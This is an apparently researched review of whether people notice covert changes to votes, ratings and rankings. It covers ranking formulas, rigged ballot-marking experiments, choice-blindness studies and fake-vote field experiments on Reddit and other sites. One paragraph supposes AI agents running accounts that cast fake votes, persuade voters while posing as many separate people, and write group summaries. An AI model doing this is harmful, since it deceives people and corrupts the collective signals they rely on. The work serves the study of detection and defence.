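# Can people detect covert automated changes to votes, ratings and rankings?

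## How votes and rankings are produced, and where they can be altered

A collective signal is a number, an order or a summary that combines the inputs of many people, such as a vote total, star rating, poll result or ranked list. Groups use these signals to decide what to read, what to buy, what to believe and whom to elect. A covert change is a change to a signal or its inputs that nobody discloses to the people who rely on the signal. For example, someone might rewrite a stored vote in a site's database or, without access to the database, buy a few hundred extra votes.

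Researchers in several fields have studied whether people notice when votes or answers have been altered. Psychologists swap the answers that volunteers have just given and watch for a reaction. Election-security researchers tamper with voting machines in mock polling places, and computer scientists study manipulated votes on social sites. They all use the term "detection" but do not always count the same thing, so their figures are hard to compare.

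### From a click to a ranked page

Reddit is a large site for sharing and discussing links, made up of topic communities called subreddits. Any logged-in user may vote a link up or down, as *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) describes. For each vote, the site records the account, the post and whether the vote was up or down. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A ranking formula combines the score with the post's age to set the order of posts on the page. Later readers start near the top of the list, so the ranking influences which posts they read and vote on.

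The developers of Lemmy, open-source software for running forums of this kind, publish their formula. Lemmy's *Ranking Algorithm* gives the rank of a post as:

rank = 10,000 × log(max(1, 3 + score)) / (hours since submission + 2)^1.8

A two-hour-old post with 20 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 16 and, with logarithms to base 10, a rank of about 1,055. A post one hour older needs a score of 79 to rank above it. Ten more upvotes raise the younger post's rank to about 1,206, and the older post then needs a score of 151 to stay ahead, so ten votes on the younger post offset 72 on the older one. The developers chose a logarithm because votes tend to snowball, and they wanted the first ten votes to matter as much as the next hundred.

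Lobsters, a smaller forum about computing, uses a different formula with a similar effect. Raykar (2026) analysed the site's public code in *How the Lobsters front page works*. A post there needs roughly ten times the votes to rank as high as an otherwise equal post submitted 22 hours later. Some tags, such as the one for rants, lower a post's rank from the start. A link submitted by its own author gets a small bonus, equal to a head start of five and a half hours.

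Other sites disclose less. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied r/popular, Reddit's site-wide feed of trending posts. Its algorithm is proprietary, and they could say only that the ranking likely uses recency, the rate of comments and the score. Hacker News, a technology forum owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator, publishes an outline of its ranking method but not the details. According to its FAQ, the basic formula divides points by a power of the time since submission. User flags, anti-abuse software, a demotion for overheated discussions, weights for particular accounts or sites, and moderators' decisions also affect a post's rank.

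### Four points of alteration

A covert change can enter this path at four points, and what an ordinary user is in a position to know differs at each.

A person's input can be altered after they give it: a database may store a user's upvote as a downvote, or a voting machine may print a different candidate from the one the voter picked. People know how they voted, so they can catch the change by checking the record. Comments can be altered and checked in the same way. *Reddit CEO secretly tampered with comments from Donald Trump supporters* (The Next Web, 2016) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, admitted in November 2016 to secretly rewriting comments that insulted him. Reddit normally puts an asterisk beside an edited comment, but *Reddit’s CEO Edited User Comments* (2016) notes that none appeared. The commenters could still recognize the edits because they knew what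 they had written.

This private knowledge helps only if the user can see the record that counts. A site could display the correct arrow but count a different vote. Ballot-marking devices, which print a paper ballot for officials to count after the voter makes choices on a screen, raise a similar problem. Malicious software could show the right choices on the review screen and print different ones. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) starts from this concern.

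Fake inputs, by contrast, leave every genuine record intact. An operator runs coordinated accounts, which appear independent but serve the operator's goal, and has them vote. Reddit's *Disrupting Communities* policy forbids this kind of vote manipulation, including through multiple accounts, voting services and automation. Every honest user who checks their own vote will find it correct, but the total will be wrong, and nobody knows from their own experience what it should be. Reddit's staff can see which accounts voted, but not how many different people control them.

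Reddit slightly distorts the vote counts it displays, a practice called fuzzing. *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016) reported Christopher Slowe of Reddit's explanation that the aim is to make it harder for cheaters to tell whether their efforts are working. Fuzzing also affects honest users, because someone who votes and watches the total cannot conclude much from whether it moves by one.

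An operator can also change the order or content of a page while every vote and total stays correct, for example by giving one source extra weight or burying a post. Readers can see the page but usually have no correct version to compare it with. Hacker News tells users that an older post with fewer points can rank higher because rank does not depend on votes and time alone. Anyone can look up the authors' bonus on Lobsters because the code is public, but on a closed site readers could not distinguish such a bonus from favouritism. Comparing pages with other readers helps only where everyone should see the same list, as on r/popular, because differences between personalised feeds are expected and reveal very little.

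AI agents can influence a vote without interfering with the count. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts over many steps, for example by running an account. An agent that only casts votes adds fake inputs like any other automated account. But an agent can also argue with people who are about to vote, in which case the votes are genuine and the total and ranking reflect them correctly. The voters know how they voted and roughly why, but not whether the commenters who persuaded them were all different people. Agents can also write the group's summary of a long discussion. Contributors can check whether the summary kept their own point, and a patient reader can compare it with the whole thread, but most people read a summary to avoid reading the thread.

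### Noticing, reporting and attribution

If a change leaves a clue, someone still has to notice it. Noticing means becoming aware, unprompted or when asked, that something is wrong. Reporting means telling someone who can act on it, and is always rarer than noticing. Attribution means showing that a covert change, rather than error or chance, caused the anomaly, and identifying who made the change.

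A common standard for voting systems requires that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, object that "undetectable" does not specify who must detect the change, how that person can prove it or what happens next. In their example, a voter touches candidate A on the screen and the paper shows candidate B. The voter can see the error but cannot prove it to anyone else, because the ballot is secret and nobody else saw where the voter touched the screen.

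Appel and colleagues therefore propose two stricter requirements. A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault alters the outcome, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct. If a system is not defensible, nobody can refute false claims that the machines altered the outcome. Like the voter, a Reddit user whose upvote has vanished would struggle to prove it, because a screenshot is easy to fake and even a genuine one shows only what the screen displayed.

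Many people never report an error, so the question of what caused it does not come up. A voter who sees the wrong name may assume that their own finger slipped. Appel and colleagues add, on anecdotal evidence, that many voters are too timid to request a new ballot or do not know that they may. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), a paper in the sociology of law, describes a similar pattern. People must first perceive an injury ("naming"), then hold someone responsible ("blaming"), then demand a remedy ("claiming"), and only a tiny fraction of the events that could lead to an open dispute do so.

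An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody noticed. If 40 people notice a change and each independently has a one in fifty chance of reporting it, the probability that nobody reports it is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Some election officials nonetheless rely on passive testing, which means watching for a rise in the number of printed ballots that voters hand back as spoiled. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) argues that this cannot reliably reveal faults large enough to change who wins. A lack of complaints tells us even less about fake votes or a rearranged page, because users have no private knowledge that would reveal the change.

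### How researchers measure noticing

Nobody can observe noticing directly. Researchers infer it from what people say or do, and the figure moves with the method.

The strictest method counts only spontaneous complaints. It is often used in experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's own recorded choice has been swapped. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two photographs was more beautiful, sometimes showed them the one they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. It counted any sign of a mismatch in the spoken explanation as a report. *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, which changed survey statements after people had rated them, also counted participants who simply corrected their rating.

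Such counts depend on both whether people notice a change and whether they are willing to mention it. Grassi and colleagues had not told participants to report mismatches, so they later asked those who had noticed but kept quiet why they had done so. The answers participants could choose from included having pressed the wrong key, a computer fault, hesitation, indifference, and a belief that the swap was part of the experiment.

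Asking open questions afterwards identifies some of the people who noticed something but didn't say so at the time. Interviewers usually start with broad questions to avoid giving the answer away. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* first asked participants what they thought of the questionnaire, then whether anything had seemed odd, and only then revealed the trick. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, a study of bystanders at a staged party with signs of sexual assault, separated people who mentioned the signs unprompted from those who recalled them only after a prompt, then asked both groups whether they had acted. Open questions still miss anyone who has forgotten what they saw or did not think it worth mentioning.

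A direct question ("did you notice that we altered your answers?") instead overstates how many people noticed. Some people will say yes because they dislike admitting that they missed the change, or because the question explains a vague unease they had felt. Researchers can guard against this by asking for specifics. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* checked whether participants who claimed to have noticed could identify the altered items. Grassi and colleagues gave people a sheet of all the photograph pairs, in a new order, and asked them to mark the swapped ones.

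In a forced-choice test, people can't play it safe by saying they noticed nothing. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, the experimenters pretended that some participants had seen altered choices and others had not, and asked each person which group they had been in. A researcher can also show someone an altered page and an unaltered one and ask which is which. However, people who guess will be right half the time, and others will choose correctly from an impression too faint for them to have acted on.

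Suppose 100 people see an altered page and 40 of them notice the change. Ten say so at the time, and 30 mention it when asked an open question. When asked directly whether they noticed a change, all 40 say yes, but so do 15 of the others. In a forced choice between two answers, 70 people answer correctly: the 40 who noticed and, by guessing, half of the other 60. The measured detection rate could therefore be 10%, 30%, 55% or 70%, depending on the method used.

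### Detection rates and false alarm rates

The detection rate is the share of real changes that a person or a monitoring system catches. A figure means little unless its author says whether it counts noticing a change or reporting it, and among which people. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* separates voters who don't look at the printed ballot from voters who look and miss the error. If 20 out of 100 voters look and 15 of them catch the change, the rate is 15% of all voters but 75% of those who looked. Most of the misses in this example come from voters who didn't look, which is a reason to get more people to look, through voter education or instructions from poll workers. If many voters looked and still missed the change, that would be a reason to make the ballot more legible.

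The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered cases wrongly flagged as altered. Measuring it requires cases in which nothing happened, and many studies have none. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) added such cases to experiments on why people fail to report plainly visible objects while concentrating on something else. Some participants were shown no unexpected object but were still asked whether they had noticed anything unusual.

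In the invented example, suppose that 25 of 100 people who saw an unaltered page also answer yes to the direct question. If people who missed the change say yes equally often, the share who really noticed is (55 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 40%. That correction treats noticing as all or nothing. Nartker and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree and use signal detection theory, in which each person has a criterion, a level of evidence above which they will say yes. The theory separates how well people can tell the two cases apart (sensitivity, d′) from how readily they say yes (bias, c):

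d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A group that catches 69% of changes and flags 31% of unaltered pages has a d′ of about 1 and no bias. A more cautious group that catches 50% and flags 16% also has a d′ of about 1, but has a bias of about 0.5 towards saying that a page is unaltered. The two groups are equally good at telling altered from unaltered pages, but the first would look much better in a study that published only detection rates.

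The normal workings of voting sites often produce anomalies that users could mistake for tampering. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) reports that the site recalculated a story's position when somebody voted for it, and otherwise recalculated one story picked at random from the top 50 every 30 seconds. A story that had stopped attracting votes could therefore sit in the wrong place for many minutes. *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* describes how Reddit's older scoring rules sometimes deflated scores so sharply that posts appeared to be under mass attack.

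## When a person's own vote or answer is changed

To catch a change to their own vote or answer, people need only look at the record and remember what they chose, so this should be the easiest covert change to detect unaided.

The evidence comes from mock elections with rigged voting machines and from experiments on choice blindness.

### A mock election with dishonest machines

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a realistic polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in July and September 2019. They bought touchscreen voting machines on eBay and reprogrammed them as ballot-marking devices, which 241 library visitors used to vote in 13 contests from the city's 2018 midterm ballot.

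The researchers told visitors the study was about the usability of a new type of voting machine. The review screen showed every choice correctly, but the software changed one randomly chosen contest on the printed ballot. The printout might show a different candidate, no candidate, or a vote in a contest the visitor had left blank. Visitors then carried the ballot across the room and fed it into a scanner on top of a ballot box.

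An observer noted who looked at the printed ballot for at least two seconds, and the researchers recorded who told a poll worker that something was wrong. In an exit survey, the researchers asked whether people had noticed anything odd about the ballot, and they counted an answer only if it identified the altered contest.

Ninety-one people voted without being prompted to check their ballots. About 40% of them looked at the ballot, and six (6.6%) told a poll worker about the error. With so few reports, the true reporting rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%. How many reports would justify an alarm depends on how close the election is. Listing every candidate on the ballot, rather than only the voter's choices, made no measurable difference. The other 150 people each voted under one of six interventions.

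| Condition | People | Looked at the ballot | Identified the altered contest in the survey | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 91 | 39.7% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Near the scanner, poll worker says the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Near the scanner, poll worker asks whether the voter has reviewed each selection | 31 | 38.7% | 19.4% | 12.9% |
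| Written list of choices, plus the statement about the official record | 13 | 100.0% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Written list of choices, plus the question about reviewing | 21 | 95.2% | 71.4% | 85.7% |

In the last group, more people reported a problem to a poll worker than identified the contest in the survey, probably because the survey count left out anyone who wrote only that something was wrong.

The sign had no measurable effect, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. The reminder at check-in, which came before voters had a ballot to check, didn't raise reporting either. Reporting was somewhat higher when poll workers spoke to voters who were about to scan their ballots. Eight of the 56 such voters without a list reported the error (14%), but with samples this small, chance could explain the improvement. Only the combination of a list and a direct question raised reporting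 by more than chance could plausibly explain.

That last result calls for caution because the researchers had drawn up the list at random, with candidates from several parties. Voters who used it were following someone else's instructions and may have been checking that they had obeyed. Eight of the 34 people who received a list departed from it, most of them to vote for Democrats. Only one of the eight noticed the altered contest, compared with 73% of those who kept to the list. Bernhard and colleagues tentatively recommend that voters bring their own lists, but they did not test this. Checking also takes time, which a busy polling place would have to allow for. People who received extra instructions spent an average of 83 seconds between printing and scanning, compared with 50 seconds for the others.

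People who noticed the change took an average of 121 seconds to submit their ballots, while those who missed it took 43. Voters were slightly more likely to notice changes to prominent contests. Among unprompted voters whose altered contest was one of the first five, such as governor or US senator, 14% identified it. Party labels also helped some people. Of 105 people who voted for a single party throughout, 15 noticed the error, and six of them wrote that they did so because they saw a candidate from the wrong party. Malicious software could make detection less likely by altering the ballots of people who split their votes between parties or leave contests blank.

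Some people who noticed a discrepancy did not suspect the machine. Of the 44 who mentioned one in the survey, five said they might have made the mistake themselves. Others had not understood that the paper ballot mattered. One had expected the touchscreen to register the vote and was surprised to receive a paper ballot. Thirteen people volunteered that they had not reviewed the ballot or should have done so.

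### Ability to check and willingness to check

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore ran a similar mock election at Rice University in Houston for *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, which separates voters who don't look at the printed ballot from those who look but miss the error. Of the 108 participants, 25 examined the printed ballot, and 19 of those 25 (76%) found at least one change. Written and spoken reminders raised the share who examined it from 2% to 44%. People were also more likely to examine a ballot with five contests (33%) than one with 40 (14%).

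With only 25 people behind it, the 76% is a rough estimate, and anything from 55% to 91% would be consistent with the data.

In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) then required everyone to check. Before the voting began, they told 64 people to find every place where the printed ballot differed from how they had voted. Each person voted from a prepared list, could use the list while checking, and marked any errors on the paper. Every ballot contained at least one change and some contained ten. Across 1,440 contests, the participants missed three changes and flagged one correct entry as an error.

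The reported accuracy is 99.8%. This measure is generous because most of the contests were unaltered, so someone who flagged nothing would have scored about 84%. But the result is also strong when changed and correct entries are counted separately. If each version of the experiment had the same number of participants, the ballots contained 224 changes. Participants caught 221 of them, a detection rate of 98.7%, and wrongly flagged one of 1,216 correct entries, a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

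People can check a ballot almost perfectly, but they mostly don't when left to themselves, and those who look can still miss a change. In Michigan, 36 of the unprompted voters looked at their ballots, and only seven of them (19%) identified the change. When poll workers said that the paper was the official record, 23 of 25 voters looked and four reported the error, a similar share of those who looked.

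Voters with a list did far better. In the two Michigan groups that had one, 23 of the 33 people who looked at their ballots reported the error. That is 70%, close to the 76% in Houston, where everybody had a list. Kortum and colleagues acknowledge that the list almost certainly helped, since voters could compare two pieces of paper instead of relying on memory. A voter without a list may not remember much about their choice for a minor judgeship. The Houston experiments therefore show how well voters detect changes when they have something to check against, not how well they do from memory.

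Voters in real elections spend little time checking their printed ballots. Georgia's secretary of state's office commissioned a study in which observers watched more than 4,000 voters at 39 precincts on election day in November 2020. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained the study through a records request. A fifth of the voters did not check their ballots at all, 31% looked for less than a second, 30% for one to five seconds, and 19% for longer.

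Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the study showed voters reviewing their ballots for accuracy, but the timings suggest otherwise. Participants in the 2022 Houston experiment took an average of 57 seconds to check five contests and 226 seconds to check 40, or roughly six to eleven seconds per contest. They were also marking errors, so a quick reader could perhaps go faster. Even so, five seconds might be enough to find one's choice for president but not to check a whole ballot.

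Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore expected real voters to check their ballots more often than the participants in their Houston study, who had nothing at stake. Voters in Georgia did at least glance at the paper more often than the unprompted Houston participants, although the Houston study may not have counted a glance of under a second as examining the ballot.

DeMillo, Kadel and Marks had made similar observations in Tennessee for *What Voters are Asked to Verify Affects Ballot Verification* (2018). According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 53% of voters reviewed their ballots but often failed to find errors. Appel, in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, takes the study to show that voters don't try to verify machine-marked ballots and can't do so effectively.

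The 2022 experiment, in which voters verified their ballots very effectively, suggests that the second half of that verdict is wrong as a general statement. It is more convincing as a statement about memory. DeMillo, Kadel and Marks noted that people in experiments will agree with an authoritative-sounding account of events that never happened, and they doubted that voters could verify a printed ballot from memory.

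More recently, researchers have studied why voters don't check their ballots. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published detailed observations of 35 voters. The voters had no strong habit of verifying printed ballots, and using a ballot-marking device did not by itself encourage one. *Check it to Protect it* (2025) studied 60 Rice undergraduates voting in mock elections to find out what leads people to verify a ballot. The Michigan and Houston teams both suggest giving voters a separate place to check their ballots before they reach the ballot box, but neither has tested one.

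The Michigan reporting rate of about 7% is still the estimate to use for voters who get no help, though it is based on six reports in one unusually well-educated city. The 86% rate among voters who had a list of candidates and were asked a direct question shows what a polling place might achieve, but it comes from 21 people who were voting for candidates they hadn't chosen themselves.

### Explaining answers they never gave

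A voter who never looks at the paper cannot notice a change to it. In choice blindness experiments, by contrast, the researcher shows people the altered answer and asks them to talk about it.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested this in two Swedish cities during the 2010 general election, a close race between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line running from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other. They then marked how far they agreed with 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, for example that petrol taxes should rise.

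While participants filled in the questionnaire, the experimenter watched and secretly wrote a second set of answers, favouring the opposite side, on a slip with adhesive on the back. When a participant returned the questionnaire, the experimenter placed a notebook over it, and the false answers stuck on top of the real ones. The experimenter then went through the form with the participant and asked for reasons. For example, someone who had wanted higher petrol taxes was asked why they wanted lower ones. Participants could change any answer they felt was wrong.

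At the end, the two of them laid a colour-coded transparent sheet over the form and counted how many answers favoured each coalition. The participant commented on the total and marked their voting intention again.

The experimenters altered the forms of 113 people, changing an average of 6.8 answers each and asking about four of those. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain, and 53% of participants corrected at least one. People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views did no better than the rest, and large alterations were no easier to catch than small ones.

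Participants left so many false answers uncorrected that 92% ended up with a total on the wrong side, and all of them accepted it as their own. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false result, against 1.7 millimetres in a comparison group with unaltered answers. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other, and a further 19% went from decided to undecided. The study also reports that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes people who were undecided throughout.

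Participants who corrected an answer said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the line, and only one person thought somebody had tampered with the form. Similarly, participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* corrected 61% of 161 altered answers, but the researchers classed only eight of 54 people as having detected the manipulation. The rest either let the answers stand or blamed the discrepancy on their own mistake.

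### The same trick in Argentina and the United States

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the Swedish survey for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Three trained magicians ran it face to face in Buenos Aires with 56 people, who detected 40% of the 131 altered answers. Nobody suspected a trick there either.

In a much larger online version, 2,472 of the people who completed it were shown altered answers. The website showed each of them four of their own answers again, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. It asked how confident they were in each answer and then whether they would like to change it. These participants asked to change 45% of the altered answers.

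Participants also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered answers, because some people change their minds or lose concentration. After correction for these false alarms, the detection rate is (45 − 7) / (100 − 7), or about 41%. Detection was around 25% for weakly held opinions and rose steeply for strong ones.

Even when people let an altered answer stand, their average confidence in it was lower, at 74 out of 100 compared with 80 for genuine answers at a similar point on the scale. Of the 816 people who changed neither altered answer, 60% were less confident in the altered pair than in the genuine pair.

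Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection and propose that a separate mechanism in the brain monitors the reasons we give ourselves. A more mundane possibility is that people compared the displayed answer with their present opinion, found it slightly off, and did not think it worth changing. In either case, the alteration had an effect that counting corrections would miss.

The false answers did not shift voting intentions. None of the face-to-face participants switched candidate. Online, 5% changed their intention, against 3.9% in the comparison group, a difference easily explained by chance. When the researchers asked why, some participants said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, and others argued that the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs. The Swedish result therefore does not hold everywhere, since Argentine voters could accept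 a false answer about a policy without reconsidering whom to vote for.

The American study produced the widest gap between two versions of the same experiment. Before the 2016 election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020, *Depolarizing American voters*) asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, then moved their answers towards the middle. In New York, 69 people had their paper forms altered by sleight of hand and corrected only 12% of the changes that they had to explain. One man had placed his mark for experience 94% of the way to Clinton's end of the line. Shown a mark at 59%, he explained that both candidates were experienced in their own fields.

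Online, 405 people each had five answers altered, and they corrected 41% of the 2,025 altered answers. Of these people, 154 corrected none and 71 corrected all five. Clinton and Trump supporters did almost equally well.

### Do people expect computers to fail?

Strandberg and colleagues suggest that the gap between 12% and 41% may come from what people think is possible. People don't expect the marks on a paper form to change, so they conclude that they made any unfamiliar mark themselves. Online participants are used to faulty websites, so they can easily suppose that the software saved the wrong answer, and correct it.

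The authors also note other differences between the two versions. Online participants were told to review their answers in case the order of the questions had influenced them, which may have led them to look for inconsistencies. They could also revise an answer silently, whereas participants in New York had to justify it aloud, and arguing for a position may commit people to it. The online study also took place closer to the election, when more voters had probably made up their minds.

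The Argentine experiments partly test whether distrust of computers explains the difference, because they asked the same 12 questions on paper and on a screen. If distrust were the main cause, online participants should have caught far more of the changes. They caught 45%, or about 41% after allowing for people who would have changed their answers anyway, compared with 40% on paper. The paper sample was small, and the website moved answers only just past the midpoint while the magicians reversed them. Still, the results give little reason to attribute most of the 29-point difference to the computer.

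People may also notice a change but say nothing because they think it is their own mistake or part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues swapped photographs on a computer screen, eight times for each of 41 people, and the participants spoke up after 56% of the swaps. When they later marked a sheet of the pairs, they picked out 84% of the swapped ones and wrongly picked about 3% of the others. Most of those who had spoken up only some of the time said they had stayed silent because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Nine of the ten who never spoke up had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

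Someone who suspects a glitch may correct an answer when a website offers the chance, but say nothing when it would mean interrupting a researcher. The ease of making a correction and the instruction to look again seem more likely causes of the American gap than beliefs about computers. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to paper or screen and keep everything else the same.

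Grassi and colleagues go further and argue that choice blindness is largely a failure to report swaps that people have noticed. Their participants' pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, even if they said nothing about it, which makes it less likely that they only worked out the swaps in hindsight. This conclusion is well supported for photographs that people chose a few seconds earlier, but it is harder to extend to the political surveys. Many of the Swedish participants were openly surprised to learn that they had argued against their original views, and marks on a dozen lines are probably harder to remember than a picture.

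Correction rates for altered survey answers thus run from 12% to 61%, and they depend more on the procedure than on the people tested. Detection also rose with repetition in Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach's *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014). Each of the 88 participants had three ratings altered, and they detected 35% of the first alterations and 47% of the third. An attacker needs to change only one vote per person, so experiments that alter several answers per person probably overstate how often people would catch the change.

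None of these experiments altered votes on a website. A forum user who votes on dozens of posts a day keeps no list of those votes, gets no reminder to check them and has little at stake in any one vote. The closest comparison is with the Michigan voters who received no help, but those voters were holding the altered record.

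## When fake votes are added to a public count

When an operator adds fake votes to a public total, people can't detect them by remembering their own votes. They have to look for clues in the total itself, in odd behaviour on the page, or in the accounts that cast the votes.

Researchers have cast votes at random on live websites and tracked what other users did next. Most wanted to measure influence, so their results are much better evidence of how far a fake vote's influence spreads than of whether anyone notices the vote.

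### How one early vote spreads

A vote can affect later votes by changing the score that the next reader sees and, on sites that rank by score, by changing how many people see the item.

The first few votes affect a post's rank the most. Under the Lemmy formula described earlier, an extra upvote on a new post with a score of 1 increases its rank by 16%, and a downvote reduces it by 21%. For a post of the same age with a score of 100, one more upvote adds only 0.2%.

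Many posts never get beyond this early stage. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) found that at least half of the Reddit posts sampled finished with a score of 2 or less, and that most comments received no votes. The paper also cites a rule of thumb that about nine in ten users of such sites only read. If that is roughly right, a small minority of voters decides what everyone else sees, and a few fake votes can have a large effect.

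Readers have good reason to consider a score. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where a queue outside suggests that other people know something about the food. That inference fails if the restaurant has paid people to queue. People have long exploited such inferences, for example by paying audience members to applaud or placing fake bids at auctions.

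### Random votes on live sites

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of a single vote in an experiment on a social news site, which they cannot name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. Comments in one group received a fake upvote as soon as they appeared, those in another received a fake downvote, and the rest received no fake vote. Random assignment was necessary because a comment with a high early score may simply be a good one.

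The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched comment. The comments with fake upvotes had final ratings 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to reach a score of at least 10, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* (2014).

These are relative increases, and voting was rare whatever score readers saw. The Daily Herald reported that users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them more than 300,000 times, or about three ratings per 100 views. The fake vote changed the behaviour of a small share of readers, but the final rating depends entirely on those who vote.

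Fake downvotes attracted more downvotes from other users, but also enough extra upvotes to offset them, so the final ratings did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people corrected the negative rating while others joined in. MIT News reported that positive herding varied by subject, appearing under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news.

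Muchnik and colleagues measured votes, and they do not report asking users whether any score had looked wrong. Sinan Aral, one of the three researchers, told reporters that the experiment "does not reveal the psychology behind people's decisions".

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar test on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program selected the newest post on the site and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the researchers recorded the final score and subtracted their own vote. They collected data on 93,019 posts.

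A fake upvote raised a post's final score by 11.02% on average, and a fake downvote lowered it by 5.15%. Much of the gain came from the few posts that became very popular. A post with a fake upvote was 7.9% more likely than an untouched post to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. A fake downvote did not reduce the chance of reaching those scores. The averages need some caution because a few hugely popular posts can shift them, but the researchers still found an effect when they excluded the top 1% of posts and when they used statistical tests less sensitive to extreme scores.

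A parallel experiment on 96,486 comments found the reverse pattern. A fake upvote did not significantly raise the average score, while a fake downvote lowered it by 37.4%. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments under a post by default, and Glenski and Weninger think that in long threads a single downvote was often enough to push a comment out of sight.

| Target of the fake vote | What set the default order | Effect of an upvote on the average final score | Effect of a downvote |
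|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site (Muchnik and colleagues) | Time of posting | 25% higher | No significant change |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | Score and age | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | Ratio of upvotes to downvotes, with 200 shown | No significant change | 37% lower |

The way each site orders comments may explain why users offset downvotes on one site and not on the other. On the unnamed site, a downvoted comment stayed where it was, so people who liked it could still find it and upvote it. On Reddit, a downvote also reduces the number of people who see the comment. But the sites differed in other ways. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence who commented on the first experiment for MIT News, described friends of the commenter stepping in to counter negative votes, whereas Reddit users mostly vote on strangers'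 comments.

Reddit does not appear to have noticed the experiment. The program cast about 129,000 votes on posts and comments, and Glenski and Weninger checked periodically that the site had not blocked their accounts or ignored their votes. Because the votes were random and favoured no particular post, this is weak evidence of how the site would have handled a campaign for one.

Glenski and Weninger don't report asking users whether they noticed the fake votes either. They cite a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own. If most users believe this, they are likely to miss both a fake vote and its influence on them.

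### An inverted song chart

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) falsified an entire music chart, a larger change than adding one vote. On their website, 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site listed 48 songs in order of popularity, with the number of earlier downloads beside each.

Once early visitors had established a ranking, the researchers reversed it in two separate copies of the market. The most popular song received the position and download count of the least popular, the second most popular swapped with the 47th, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts. Another group of participants saw no counts, and their downloads showed which songs people preferred when they couldn't see what others had chosen.

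For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, because people downloaded songs that appeared popular and neglected songs that did not. But the market as a whole did not settle into the false order. Van de Rijt reanalysed the pairs of songs that had changed places in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). In 20 of the 24 pairs, the inversion had put the less-liked song ahead, and in all 20 that song then lost part of its lead.

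These two findings are compatible. A bad song can collect more downloads than it would have under an honest chart and still collect too few to keep its false lead. The best song had to recover from the bottom of a long page. Among the second half of participants, it received 75 downloads in one market, against 74 for the song that had taken its place, and 99 against 58 in the other. The experiment ended during the recovery, so nobody knows whether every song would have regained its position.

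According to Van de Rijt, a false lead lasts only if the share of new people who choose the worse option is at least as large as the share who have chosen it so far. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A if they saw no counts, but A starts with 95% of the recorded choices. If people compromise halfway between their own taste and the count, 55% of the next group will choose A. With groups of equal size, A's displayed share then falls to 75%, and 45% of the following group choose it. The lead keeps shrinking even though the count still influences everybody.

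"Worse" here means only that fewer people choose the option when they cannot see what others chose. Van de Rijt then ran a longer online experiment with seven pairs of options, including wallpapers, pieces of music and election candidates. He gave the worse option in each pair a false lead, but the other option eventually overtook it in every trial.

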